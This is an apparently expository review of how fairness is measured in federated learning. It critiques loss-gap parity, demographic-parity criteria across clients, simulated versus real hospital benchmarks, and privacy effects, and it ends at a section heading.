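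Carey and Wu's *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* uses four fairness criteria. One of them, desert, requires clients with cleaner data to get higher accuracy. Carey and Wu estimate how noisy a client's data are from a model the client trains alone. The more evenly that model spreads its probability over several classes, the noisier they judge the data to be. The desert score is the correlation between estimated noise and accuracy across clients, and −1 is the fairest value.

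A correlation between noise and accuracy does not depend on the size of the accuracy differences. If three clients have noise scores of 1, 2 and 3, accuracies of 90%, 89% and 88% give a correlation of −1, and so do accuracies of 90%, 60% and 30%. Loss gap parity is less harsh on clients with noisy data. When the gaps are equal, a noisy client's loss exceeds a clean client's only by the difference between their attainable losses. Raising the noisy client's loss can still improve parity, but only until that client's gap matches the others'.

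### What EAGLE achieved on handwriting

Erraji and colleagues divided EMNIST's 62 character classes among ten clients using a Dirichlet split with α = 0.1. They tested a linear model and a small convolutional neural network (CNN), repeating each experiment four times. A negative gap means that the shared model had a lower loss on a client's held-out data than the model that client trained alone.

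| Model | Method | Accuracy (%) | Largest gap | Smallest gap | Gap variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | FedAvg | 69.2 | 0.106 | −0.459 | 0.033 |
| Linear | EAGLE, λ = 1 | 68.7 | 0.073 | −0.381 | 0.020 |
| Linear | EAGLE, λ = 5 | 65.0 | 0.203 | −0.245 | 0.020 |
| CNN | FedAvg | 84.4 | 0.294 | −0.512 | 0.047 |
| CNN | q-FFL, q = 1 | 83.5 | 0.097 | −0.473 | 0.028 |
| CNN | EAGLE, λ = 1 | 84.4 | 0.063 | −0.348 | 0.013 |

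The linear results are weak evidence. The drop in variance from 0.033 to 0.020 is about equal to its standard error if the runs are treated as independent, though comparing the results split by split might be clearer. About 70% of the narrowing between the largest and smallest gaps came from a smaller gain under EAGLE for the client that gained most from federation.

The CNN results are better. The variance fell by about three standard errors with no loss of accuracy, and most of the narrowing came from the client with the largest gap. But q-FFL, which uses no information about attainable losses, achieved most of that client's improvement.

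### When equal gaps come from worse models

DirtyMNIST is a set of handwritten digits that includes ambiguous images, such as a digit that could be a 4 or a 9. Erraji and colleagues divided 8,000 images among five clients and trained a CNN on them. The share of ambiguous images ranged from 0% at one client to 100% at another.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Largest gap | Smallest gap | Gap variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
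| FedAvg | 88.9 | −0.083 | −0.877 | 0.081 |
| EAGLE, λ = 0.3 | 89.7 | −0.099 | −0.896 | 0.086 |
| EAGLE, λ = 0.7 | 87.8 | −0.076 | −0.787 | 0.067 |
| EAGLE, λ = 1 | 84.3 | −0.002 | −0.506 | 0.034 |
| EAGLE, λ = 3 | 81.8 | 0.322 | 0.140 | 0.005 |

At λ = 3 the variance is a sixteenth of FedAvg's, but all five clients did worse than they would have done alone, whereas under FedAvg all five did better. The attainable losses don't depend on the training method, so each client's loss must have risen by at least 0.22. FedAvg therefore Pareto-dominates the λ = 3 model, even though the λ = 3 model looks fairest.

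Erraji and colleagues write that EAGLE improves loss gap parity and gives the best result for the worst client. Each claim holds for some setting in this test, but no single setting beats FedAvg on both measures. They acknowledge that too large a λ levels down, and readers can see this in the results they publish for the whole range of λ.

The measure used by Chu and colleagues has the same weakness. They gave photographs from CIFAR-10 to ten clients, three of whom received theirs upside down. FOCUS had a difference in gaps of 0.360 and an accuracy of 68.8%, while FedAvg had 1.115 and 65.4%. q-FFL at q = 10 had a difference of 0.379, nearly as good as FOCUS's, but its accuracy was 12.1%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

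### The levelling-down objection and replies to it

Philosophers have long objected to the view that only equality matters, because it implies that making some people worse off and nobody better off is an improvement whenever it reduces inequality. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, apply this objection to algorithms. They argue that many fairness measures reward a system for making every group worse off or for pulling the better-served groups down. A single figure for the gap also doesn't show who lost and who gained. The paper recommends requiring a minimum level of performance for every group instead.

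One reply to the levelling-down objection is that hardly anyone values equality alone. As Gustafsson (2020) points out in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, most egalitarians also value what people have, so they can say that levelling down improves equality but makes things worse overall. He argues that the objection still leaves inequality with very little weight in the overall judgement, at least on one measure of how bad inequality is. EAGLE's objective follows this mixed view, with λ as the weight on equality. The DirtyMNIST results suggest that λ = 3 is far too high.

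Another reply is that equality matters because of its effects. If two competing banks share a fraud model that works much better for one of them, the other may lose customers because of the difference, and it could benefit if the model got worse for its rival. People whose phones misread their handwriting aren't harmed in this way when the model works better for others.

A third reply concerns how the inequality arose. Someone can object to neglect during training without claiming that a worse model for everybody would be fairer. On this view, the evaluator's main job is to find out which clients were neglected during training, which requires estimating the attainable loss.

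### Estimating the attainable loss

A client's attainable loss is unknown, so Erraji and colleagues estimate it. They split each client's data into training and validation parts, train a model on the first part until the training loss stops falling, and measure its loss on the second. They note that this requires each client to have enough examples to train a good model on its own data.

If a client has too few examples, its locally trained model gives too high an estimate of the lowest loss the client could reach, which makes the gap too small. The true gap, measured against the best possible model of the same type, can't be negative, because the shared model is one of the candidates. A negative measured gap therefore means the locally trained model was not the best one.

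Erraji and colleagues' control experiment shows how large the error can be. They divided EMNIST almost evenly, so every client had the same mix of characters and equally hard data. The linear model's gaps under FedAvg ranged from −2.08 to −2.57. A loss can't be below zero, so at least one client's own model had a loss of 2.57 or more, although the shared model read 69% of characters correctly. The local models probably memorised their examples because they were trained until the training loss flattened. The variance of the gaps was 0.017 even though the clients did not differ in difficulty, so gap variances have a noise floor too.

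The error favours small clients. *Fairness in model-sharing games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2021) calculates exact errors for a simple task in which each client estimates its own average, such as a hospital's average recovery time. In one case, the two clients hold 6 and 20 samples.

| | Client with 6 samples | Client with 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Error alone | 1.67 | 0.50 |
| Error under the shared model | 1.57 | 0.49 |
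| Apparent gap | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Error with unlimited data | 0 | 0 |

The small client's error under the shared model is three times the large client's, although its data are no harder to learn from and it just has fewer of them. The small client still looks better served when judged by the apparent gap, because its gain is ten times the large client's.

Chu and colleagues avoid relying on one client's data by training a model on the pooled data of all clients with the same kind of images. This works in a simulation, where the researcher knows which clients are alike and can move their data, but it doesn't remove the problem entirely. At q = 10, q-FFL's average loss on the photographs equalled its highest client loss, so every client had the same loss and the whole 0.379 difference in gaps came from the estimates of attainable loss. Upside-down photographs should be as easy to learn as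 upright ones, so the estimates most likely differed because the pooled model for upright photographs had seven clients' data and the one for upside-down photographs had only three.

An evaluator can improve the estimate in three steps.

1. Train several candidates for each client: a local model, the shared model fine-tuned on the client's data, and the shared model as it is. Where possible, add a model trained on similar clients.
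2. Use validation data to pick the best candidate, and measure its loss on separate test data.
3. Train the local model on a quarter, a half and all of the client's training data. If its loss is still falling clearly at the end, more data would lower it further and the estimate is too high.

Apart from noise, no real model can have a loss below the attainable loss, so the estimated gap is at most the true gap. A large estimated gap is therefore good evidence that a better model for the client exists. An estimated gap near zero is much weaker evidence that the client's data are hard, especially if the client has few examples.

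A large gap does not prove that a better shared model exists, however, because clients that label the same picture differently need personalised models.

### When hard data do not excuse poor service

Loss gap parity takes each client's data as given, but data are often hard because of how someone collected them. Carey and Wu describe a network of hospitals that trains a model to recognise brain tumours. If hospital A has poor images because the network gave it less money for scanners, the network may owe hospital A's patients the same quality of care as everyone else, so equal performance is a reasonable goal. If hospital A had the same funding and chose to spend less on imaging, Carey and Wu consider it reasonable to favour the other hospitals.

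The images, losses and gaps could all be identical in both cases, so no calculation on the data can tell the cases apart. Even in the second case, the patients did not choose the scanner, and they would be the ones harmed by a worse model.

Donahue and Kleinberg make a similar point about the quantity of data. A hospital may have little data because of past and continuing discrimination or unequal access to technology. They suggest that it may even be desirable for such a hospital to have a lower error than a richer one, to begin compensating for its lack of resources. But if two hospitals have equal resources and one spends much more of its budget on collecting data, giving them equal errors might not recognise that hospital's effort.

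The proof about equal losses implies a limit on what training can do for a poorly equipped hospital. If blurred scans hold any model to 80% accuracy at hospital A, no choice of weights can raise it to 95%. Training could equalise the hospitals only by bringing the others down to 80%, which wouldn't help hospital A's patients. The network owes hospital A a better scanner. The evaluation must report the hospital's actual accuracy as well as the loss gap, because a small gap alone would make that need easy to overlook.

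### Local-only results beside the shared model

The simplest way to let readers judge whether a client is neglected or has hard data is to report its accuracy when it trains alone next to its accuracy under the shared model. Carey and Wu provide most of this information for two of their five clients. The task is to recognise traffic signs, and the clients differ in how many of their images have lens glare.

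| Model | Client with the most glare (%) | Client with the least glare (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | 89.4 | 98.1 |
| FedAvg | 93.6 | 97.1 |
| AFL | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| q-FFL, q = 0 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| Desert criterion | 46.3 | 98.3 |

Judging by the FedAvg row alone, the client with the most glare seems neglected, since its accuracy is 3.5 points behind. The local-only row suggests the opposite, because the client's data look harder and federation raised its accuracy by 4 points. However, q-FFL at q = 0, which has the same objective as FedAvg but a different solver, reaches 98.1% for this client. If the scores are comparable, glare hardly limits accuracy, and FedAvg left the client well below what a shared model could achieve for it. The scores may not be comparable, because Carey and Wu test the shared model's overall accuracy on clean images only. If they tested the individual clients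 the same way, some of the gain comes from easier test images.

The desert row is much easier to interpret. The training method scores −0.97, better than FedAvg's −0.61, and the client with the least glare gains 1.2 points over FedAvg. But the client with the most glare does 43 points worse than if it had trained alone. Even if the other client deserves more for its clean images, a loss that large gives this one a strong reason to leave.

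Training can also include this comparison with training alone as a constraint. *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation* (2026) sets a minimum participation threshold for each client and uses it as a constraint in training. In Donahue and Kleinberg's example, the shared model would fail such a test for the small client if the large client had 40 samples instead of 20, because the small client's error would be 1.73 under the shared model and 1.67 alone.

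For each client, or each group of clients of similar size, a table should give the number of training examples, the local-only result, the shared model's result and the best result from any other model the evaluator tried. The following patterns are the most useful to look for.

| Pattern | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| The shared model is clearly worse than the local one | Training neglected the client, or its data conflict with other clients' |
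| The shared model beats the local one, but another model does much better | The client is neglected even though it benefits from federation |
| All models do about equally badly, and the client has plenty of data | The data are probably hard, and the next step is to find out why |
| All models do badly, and the client has little data | The results can't separate neglect from difficulty |

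## Testing fairness between demographic groups within and across clients

A model can be equally accurate for every client and still perform differently across demographic groups. Evaluating fairness by sex, race or another sensitive attribute therefore requires comparing the groups directly, either within each client or across all clients together.

### Three criteria

Suppose a model approves (Ŷ = 1) or refuses (Ŷ = 0) loan applications. Y is 1 for applicants who would repay and 0 for the rest, and G is the applicant's group, a or b. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) is the share of group a that the model approves. Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024), in *Friends in Unexpected Places*, measure unfairness by three gaps:

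- Demographic parity compares approval rates: |P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)|.
- Equal opportunity compares approval rates among people who would repay: |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b)|.
- Equalised odds also computes this gap among people who would not repay (Y = 0), and takes the larger of the two.

A criterion holds exactly when its gap is zero. The example below shows how the criteria can disagree.

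| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 48 (80%) | 32 (80%) |
| Approved among those who would not | 4 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| Approved in total | 52 | 38 |

Equal opportunity and equalised odds hold, but the demographic parity gap is 14 points because more of the men would repay. Someone who thinks the difference in repayment reflects past discrimination may want the model to correct for it and so favour demographic parity, while someone who accepts the repayment records as they stand will prefer equal opportunity or equalised odds.

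A model that refuses everybody satisfies all three criteria, so these gaps mean little without the accuracy beside them.

### Pooled records and each client's own records

Global fairness applies a criterion to the pooled records of all clients, while local fairness applies it to each client's records separately. Either can hold without the other, as two cases show, each with two banks of equal size. In case 1, half of each bank's applicants are men. In case 2, men are 80% of the applicants at bank 1 and 20% at bank 2.

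| | Men approved (%) | Women approved (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, bank 1 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Case 1, bank 2 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Case 1, pooled | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Case 2, bank 1 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Case 2, bank 2 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Case 2, pooled | 54 | 36 | 18 |

In case 1 the two banks favour opposite sexes and the gaps cancel. In case 2 neither bank treats men and women differently, but most of the women apply to the bank that approves fewer people. When two banks are each locally fair, the pooled gap is

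(m − w) × (r_1 − r_2)

where m and w are the shares of all the men and all the women who apply to bank 1, and r_1 and r_2 are the banks' approval rates. Here that is (0.8 − 0.2) × (60 − 30) = 18 points.

A local gap is harder to justify than a pooled one. In case 1, bank 2's preference for women does not help a woman whom bank 1 refuses. In case 2, the pooled gap may exist only because bank 2's applicants are poorer, though a regulator concerned with women's access to credit would still want to know about it.

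### When one kind of fairness implies the other

Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, worked out when fairness within clients and fairness across clients occur together. They measure a gap by mutual information, the number of bits a decision reveals about a person's sex. It is zero exactly when demographic parity holds. If half the applicants are men, it reaches 1 bit when the decision fully reveals the person's sex. The 20-point gaps in case 1 correspond to 0.029 bits, and the 18-point gap in case 2 corresponds to 0.024 bits.

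They then split the disparity into three parts, none of which can be negative:

- global disparity = unique part + redundant part
- local disparity = unique part + masked part

The unique part appears both within clients and in the pooled data. The redundant part appears only in the pooled data, because a person's client gives information about their sex, as in case 2. The masked part appears only within clients and cancels out when the data are pooled, as in case 1.

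The theorems follow almost directly from these two sums. If every client is locally fair, the unique and masked parts are zero, so the model is globally fair exactly when the redundant part is also zero. The redundant part is zero if men and women are spread over the clients in the same proportions, or if the model approves the same share of people at every client. In the formula for two banks, either condition makes one of the factors zero.

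Global fairness does not guarantee local fairness, even when men and women are spread evenly across clients. Case 1 has such a spread, but its two 20-point gaps do not show up in the pooled figures. The guarantee holds only when the masked part is zero. Hamman and Dutta show that the masked part is zero if, among people who got the same decision, knowing their client reveals nothing more about their sex. An evaluator can check the spread of men and women before training, but can check this condition only on a finished model.

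A model can always be fair both within and across clients, since approving everybody satisfies both requirements, but imposing them can lower accuracy. Hamman and Dutta compute the highest accuracy any model could reach under limits on both disparities, given counts of people by sex, client and true outcome. In a synthetic example where one client's records are 90% women and the other's 90% men, a model with no disparity within or across clients cannot exceed 64% accuracy.

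### Building demographic splits

Most of these tests use census data, which record sex and race. The usual dataset is Adult, which has 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The records don't come divided among clients, so researchers split them into simulated ones.

Hamman and Dutta divided the Adult dataset between two clients in three ways. The first split was random, and the second gave one client mostly women and the other mostly men. The third skewed sex and label together by giving one client high-earning men and low-earning women and the other client everyone else, then shuffling some records between the two. The researchers trained a model with FedAvg on each split, then again with each client adding a penalty on its own demographic parity gap.

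| Split | Training | Local disparity (bits) | Global disparity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | FedAvg | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Random | With local penalty | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Sex skew | FedAvg | 0.001 | 0.043 |
| Sex skew | With local penalty | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Sex and income skew | FedAvg | 0.176 | 0.032 |
| Sex and income skew | With local penalty | 0.094 | 0.042 |

The penalty reduced both local and global disparity only on the random split. The sex-skewed split had little local disparity to remove, and its global disparity grew. Hamman and Dutta write that the penalty made disparities worse on both skewed splits, but it nearly halved the local disparity on the other skewed split. They don't report variation between runs, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

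Splitting data by state comes closest to a natural split. Yang and colleagues used a newer collection of census data and treated each of the 50 US states and Puerto Rico as a client. But they scaled the input features by 60% in six of them to make the clients differ more, so their result no longer describes real states. They split the Adult dataset into five clients with different degrees of imbalance between men and women.

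The symbol α means different things in different papers. In Hamman and Dutta's experiments, it is the share of women at one client. In *GLOCALFAIR* (Meerza, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a larger α makes the split of the sensitive attribute more even, as in a Dirichlet split, but the paper generates the split from a power law. An α of 0.33 gives every client the same share of women in Hamman and Dutta's version of Adult, but produces very uneven clients in most other papers.

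### When each client is a whole group

In an early test, Mohri and colleagues split the Adult dataset into people with and without a doctorate and gave each group to a separate client. Li and colleagues reused this split to compare q-FFL with AFL. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Method | All records | Doctorate | No doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| q-FFL, q = 0 (FedAvg's objective) | 83.2 | 69.9 | 83.3 |
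| AFL | 82.5 | 73.0 | 82.6 |
| q-FFL, smaller q | 82.6 | 74.1 | 82.7 |
| q-FFL, larger q | 82.3 | 74.4 | 82.4 |

When each of two clients has data from only one group, the gap in accuracy between clients is also the gap between groups, so a method for client fairness can be tested as a method for group fairness. Li and colleagues describe their definition of fairness as a relaxed form of accuracy parity in such cases. But the groups can't be compared within either client.

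The gain also helps few people. The averages imply that people with a doctorate make up roughly 1% of the test records, or 160 people if the test set has 16,000 records, about the usual size for Adult. Raising their accuracy by 4.5 points means about seven more correct predictions, while the 0.9-point loss for everyone else means about 145 fewer. q-FFL's 1.4-point lead over AFL is only about 1.3 standard errors.

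The groups also differ in accuracy, which is not one of the three criteria above. A model could be equally accurate for both groups and still overestimate one group's income while underestimating the other's.

### Clients biased in different directions

Most tests assume that every client is biased against the same group. *FeDa4Fair* (Heilmann, Corbucci et al., 2025) presents a library that produces clients with conflicting biases, and the April 2026 version comes with twelve ready-made datasets. In half of them, clients differ in the attribute on which they are most biased, such as sex for some and race for others. In the other half, clients differ in which value of a single attribute has the largest gap. Both kinds are available with a few large clients or many small ones.

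| Source | Clients (large, small) | Conflict between attributes | Conflict within one attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census, 2018 | 51, then 111 or 100 | Sex and race | Five racial groups |
| Dutch census | 50, 150 | Sex and marital status | Four marital statuses |
| CelebA (photographs of celebrities) | 50, 150 | Sex and hair colour | Black and blond hair |

The user sets each client's bias by choosing a group, such as women, and two probabilities. The first is the probability that the library deletes a record in that group with a negative label, and the second is the probability that it changes a negative label in that group to a positive one. For large federations, the user can set a mean and a spread for a set of clients, and the library draws each client's probabilities from a normal distribution. The library can also target a combination of attributes, such as women within one racial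 group.

Both operations raise the group's share of positive labels. If a client has 100 women of whom 40 have a positive label, deleting half of the 60 negative records raises the share from 40% to 57%, and flipping a tenth of the 60 to positive raises it to 46%. This widens the gap with men if women had the higher share and narrows it if they had the lower share.

On the US census data, the researchers deleted between 10% and 60% of the targeted records in 31 of the 51 clients. When the attribute was sex, they listed the targeted value as 2, the census code for women. Women earn less than men on average, so deleting low-earning women would usually shrink the gap between them. So either the code deletes different records from those the paper describes, or some clients end up biased against men. Anyone who uses these datasets should first compute each group's rates.

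Heilmann and colleagues measure demographic disparity, the largest difference between one group's rate and everyone else's. They compared federated models with models that each client trained alone. Under FedAvg, most clients in the US census test had larger gaps by both sex and race than under their own models. The researchers then set two fair training methods, PUFFLE and Reweighing, to reduce the gap by sex, and that gap fell at every client. The gap by race was smaller than under FedAvg but larger than under the clients' own models, except in a few states such as Alaska and Vermont.

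A client whose main disparity is racial may therefore be better off training alone. The result does not show that fair training fails, though, because the methods were not set to reduce racial gaps. A clearer conflict appears among the small clients in the Dutch data, where PUFFLE reduced the marital-status gap at the clients most biased on marital status but increased it at those most biased on sex.

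In the test with five racial groups, the residual category "Others" became the group with the largest gap at more clients after federated training, and at still more under the two fair methods. Heilmann and colleagues conclude that federation harms underrepresented groups. Some of this pattern could be noise, because the largest gap often belongs to a small group with a noisy rate. If a state's test set has 20 people from a group with a true rate of 35%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 11 points, which is more than the 9-point gap the researchers required at each client.

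The library reports gaps for each attribute, for each value and for combinations of attributes, so it is easy to publish all the gaps instead of only the largest. Heilmann and colleagues advise using the altered data only for developing and testing fair training methods, because the data no longer describe the populations they came from.

### A method scored at both levels

Meerza and colleagues designed GLOCALFAIR to reduce global and local gaps together. Each client trains under a constraint that keeps every group's false positive and false negative rates close to the client's overall rates. The server then sorts the clients' updates by how unequal their values are and gives less weight to the more unequal ones, because Meerza and colleagues found that a few large values tend to dominate the updates of biased clients. This inequality is an indirect signal of bias, but the server can use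 it without receiving any counts of men and women.

The table shows results on the Adult dataset, with gaps on a scale from 0 to 1. GIFAIR-FL, q-FFL and FedAvg do not take sex into account, while FairFed and FedFB are designed to reduce demographic gaps.

| Method | Gap by sex, pooled | Gap by sex, average client | Most minus least accurate client (points) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.30 | 0.21 | 34.6 | 83.8 |
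| q-FFL | 0.28 | 0.18 | 28.0 | 81.5 |
| GIFAIR-FL | 0.23 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 82.7 |
| FairFed | 0.12 | 0.15 | 25.0 | 77.5 |
| FedFB | 0.10 | 0.14 | 27.3 | 79.0 |
| GLOCALFAIR | 0.08 | 0.11 | 17.3 | 81.2 |

GIFAIR-FL's results vary least across clients, but its gap between men and women, pooled over all clients, is nearly three times GLOCALFAIR's. FairFed and FedFB have small gaps by sex but large differences between clients. A good score on client fairness is therefore weak evidence of fairness between men and women.

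Reductions in the pooled gap also overstate the improvement that people at a given client would notice. Compared with FedAvg, FairFed cut the pooled gap by 60% but the average client's gap by only 29%. GLOCALFAIR cut them by 73% and 48%.

About 76% of the people in the Adult dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicts this for everyone has an accuracy of 76% and no gap between groups in its predictions. FairFed's accuracy of 77.5% is barely higher. GLOCALFAIR makes a better tradeoff, with an accuracy of 81.2%, 2.6 points below FedAvg.

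Meerza and colleagues call the gap an equalised odds difference, but their printed formula omits the true outcome, which would make it a demographic parity gap. The formula appears to be a misprint. The paper separately measures demographic parity as the distance between one group's rate and the overall rate, which cannot exceed the gap between two groups' rates. Under FedAvg, however, this distance is 0.35, which is larger than the reported gaps by sex (0.30) and race (0.32).

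Giving clients different models can also reduce local gaps. Yang and colleagues train several models and let each client pick the one that minimises

γ × (loss on its own data) + (1 − γ) × (gap on its own data)

At γ = 1 the client optimises only for accuracy, with no fairness term. Yang and colleagues found that personalisation can reduce local gaps even then, perhaps because a client benefits from the other clients' more varied data. Personalisation gives clients different models, so the evaluator has to compute the pooled gap from each client's own predictions.

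### Counting groups without seeing the records

Researchers can compute these gaps because they hold the whole dataset, but in a real federation the server has access to neither the records nor the protected attributes. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026) claims that clients cannot directly pool outcomes by protected attribute without violating privacy constraints.

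The pooled gap can be computed from totals alone. In case 2, if each bank has 100 applicants, bank 1 reports that it approved 48 of 80 men and 12 of 20 women, and bank 2 reports that it approved 6 of 20 men and 24 of 80 women. Together they approved 54 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women. Each client reports four counts for demographic parity and eight for equalised odds. Hamman and Dutta note that clients can supply the counts for their accuracy limit in the same way.

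The counts are sensitive because they reveal how each bank treats women. Cryptographic methods can hide them. For instance, bank 1 adds a secret random number to its count and bank 2 subtracts the same number, so the server learns only the sum. With just two banks, each can still find the other's count by subtracting its own from the published total, but the method works with many banks.

Secure totals cannot reveal local gaps, however. In case 1 the server would receive totals of 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, which show no gap. Each client has to compute its own gap first. The clients could then use the same method to count how many of them have a gap above, say, 10 points.

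Such a scheme relies on clients reporting honestly. *OursFed* (Xin, Lu and colleagues) analyses a federation that pays clients according to the fairness they report, and proves that clients do best by claiming the highest level. It proposes contracts that link the reward to the amount of data a client must contribute, so that clients do better by reporting truthfully. Clients lack this motive to exaggerate in a federation that doesn't pay for fairness, but a bank may still prefer not to report that it refuses women more often than men.

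These tests require users' demographic attributes, which clients may not know. A phone keyboard app does not need its user's race to work, and European data protection law limits collection to what a purpose requires. Researchers could look up the sex of Shakespeare's characters, but they cannot do that for phone owners. The evaluator can recruit volunteers who state their attributes and agree to run the model on their own data, although volunteers may differ from other users.

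### Noise and small groups

Differential privacy protects individuals by adding random noise to published counts or to the model updates that clients send. A smaller privacy budget ε means more noise and stronger protection.

Adding noise to counts distorts the rates of small groups most. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 people. It shifts the approval rate by about 0.2 percentage points in a group of 5,000, but by about 20 points in a group of 50, making the smaller group's rate useless. If 50 clients each add this much noise to their own counts, the standard deviation of the total rises to about 71, and even the large group's rate is off by about 1.4 points. Adding the noise once, to a securely computed total, makes fairness measurements much more accurate.

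Noise in training can also make the model itself less fair, because a small group's influence on an update is easier to hide. *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* compares noise with homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted updates, and secure multi-party computation, which splits each update into shares. It reports that noise increased the disparity between clients by up to 20% on skewed data. Encryption kept fairness within 5% of the baseline, but took two to three times as much computation. The paper recommends cryptographic techniques for health and finance.

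Encryption hardly affects fairness, which makes sense because it leaves the updates practically unchanged. The evidence about noise is less clear. On skewed handwritten digits with q-FFL, the variance of client losses was 0.015 at ε = 2 and 0.073 at ε = 8, so the runs with the most noise had the smallest disparity. The study's text describes disparity as falling when ε grows, but in these results it rises. A model that learned little because of the noise could be about equally bad for every client, which would explain the pattern. The table does not include accuracy, so readers cannot check this.

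The study also measures differences between clients, not between men and women or racial groups. To measure how noise affects a small demographic group, an evaluator would have to train two models on the same split, one with noise and one without, and compare the group's error rates using exact counts for both.

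## Checking whether a benchmark result holds for real clients

Most evidence that a training method makes federated learning fairer comes from simulated clients. Hospitals choosing a method need to know whether they would see the same gains on their own records, which differ between hospitals in more ways than splitting a dataset by label can reproduce.

### What fairness studies test on

Taik and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on fairness or bias in federated learning. They searched the computer science index DBLP for work published up to December 2024 and excluded theses and papers they could not access. Most of the papers divided a centralised dataset, such as CIFAR-10 or Adult, among synthetic clients. Fewer than 10% tested on domain-specific data.

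Healthcare is the most common motivation among papers on equal performance across clients, but only five of these papers used domain-specific data. Of 26 papers on rewarding clients for their contributions, one ran experiments on data relevant to its stated application. Taik and colleagues acknowledge that their annotation involved judgement, but a few misclassified papers would not change the finding that few papers used data relevant to their application.

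Simulations that vary only the label proportions across clients can miss harms caused by differences in hardware and connections, because simulated clients usually have identical equipment. In practice, an old phone may be unable to run the chosen model, and a clinic with a slow connection may return its update after the deadline, so the server ignores it. A method could perform equally well for every client in simulation and still leave out the worst-equipped clients in practice.

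The main argument for simulated clients is that researchers can control how they differ, as Taik and colleagues acknowledge. Naseer, Azhar and Butt (2026) show the benefit of this control in *MedFL-Stress*. They divided 314 brain scans almost equally among four artificial hospitals. One kept its scans unchanged, and the others had altered contrast, shifted brightness, or added noise and blur. The model had to outline tumours and was scored by the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when its outline matches the reference exactly and 0 when the two do not overlap.

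The gap between the best and worst hospitals was 0.055 for a single model trained on all the scans together and 0.085 under FedAvg. About two-thirds of the FedAvg gap therefore existed without federation, though this estimate is rough because each figure comes from one run. The altered images are the obvious cause of that part. The same comparison could not identify the cause in real hospitals, which differ in their scanners, patients and annotators all at once. Heilmann and colleagues' FeDa4Fair library similarly lets users control each client's bias.

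### What hospital data add

*FLamby* (Cyffers, Grimberg and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known collection with real client boundaries. It has seven healthcare datasets with two to six clients each, and the table describes five of them.

| Task | What a client is | Examples per client |
|---|---|---|
| Detect heart disease | Hospital | 303, 261, 130, 46 |
| Classify skin lesions | Imaging system | 12,413, 3,954, 3,363, 2,259, 819, 439 |
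| Predict breast cancer survival | Region | 311, 206, 196, 162, 162, 51 |
| Outline lung nodules | Scanner manufacturer | 670, 205, 74, 69 |
| Outline kidney tumours | Hospital or group of hospitals | 30, 16, 14, 12, 12, 12 |

Even natural splits depend on the benchmark designers' choices. Three of the six skin-lesion clients are one hospital, divided by the imaging systems it used over the years. The kidney scans came from 79 hospitals, but the federated version leaves out those with fewer than ten training scans, so it cannot be used to test how well a model works for the smallest hospitals.

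Clients also differ more in some datasets than in others. In a dataset of tissue slides, the colours clearly differ between the two hospitals. In the lung and kidney scans, brightness hardly varies between clients. In the heart data, patients' ages, blood pressure and maximum heart rate vary from hospital to hospital. A natural boundary between clients therefore does not guarantee a hard test, and an evaluator has to measure the differences.

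Real clients can also lack whole classes. Several skin-lesion clients have no images of the rarest lesions, so the usual score, the average share of each class the model recognises, covers different classes at different clients. To find the worst-served client, Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, counts only classes with at least five test images at a client.

### What they lose

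Cyffers and colleagues averaged their benchmark results over clients, which hides any unfairness between them. Malkani reran FedAvg with their settings and published the accuracy at each hospital in the heart-disease dataset. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the standard error due to the small number of test patients.

| Hospital | Training patients | Test patients | Accuracy over five runs (%) | Standard error from test patients (points) |
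|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | 199 | 104 | 72.7 ± 1.9 | 4.4 |
| Hungary | 172 | 89 | 71.7 ± 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Long Beach (VA) | 85 | 45 | 64.0 ± 5.1 | 7.2 |
| Switzerland | 30 | 16 | 65.0 ± 11.4 | 11.9 |

These data cannot show whether the FedAvg model is equally accurate at all four hospitals. It seems less accurate at the two small ones, and the spread across the four is 3.9 points. But even if the model were equally accurate at all of them, chance in the choice of test patients would typically produce a spread of more than 6 points. The ± values leave out this uncertainty because the collection fixes the test patients in advance.

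Other natural splits have the same problem. *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025) treats five hospital care units as clients, but the labour and delivery unit has only one death in its test set, so no method can be scored there. Malkani also found 17 skin images with an identical copy on the other side of the train-test split. Removing them changed the results by less than 0.16 points, but an evaluator would not know that without checking.

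*Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) compared local and federated models in larger federations of 33, 40 and 50 sites, using the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With 50 sites, the AUROC was 0.542 for local models and 0.635 for the federated model. At clinics that had not taken part, the federated model's AUROC was 0.554, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, while a model trained on pooled data reached 0.654. Testing only on participating sites would not have shown how poorly the federated model performed at new clinics.

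### Do the fairness gains recur?

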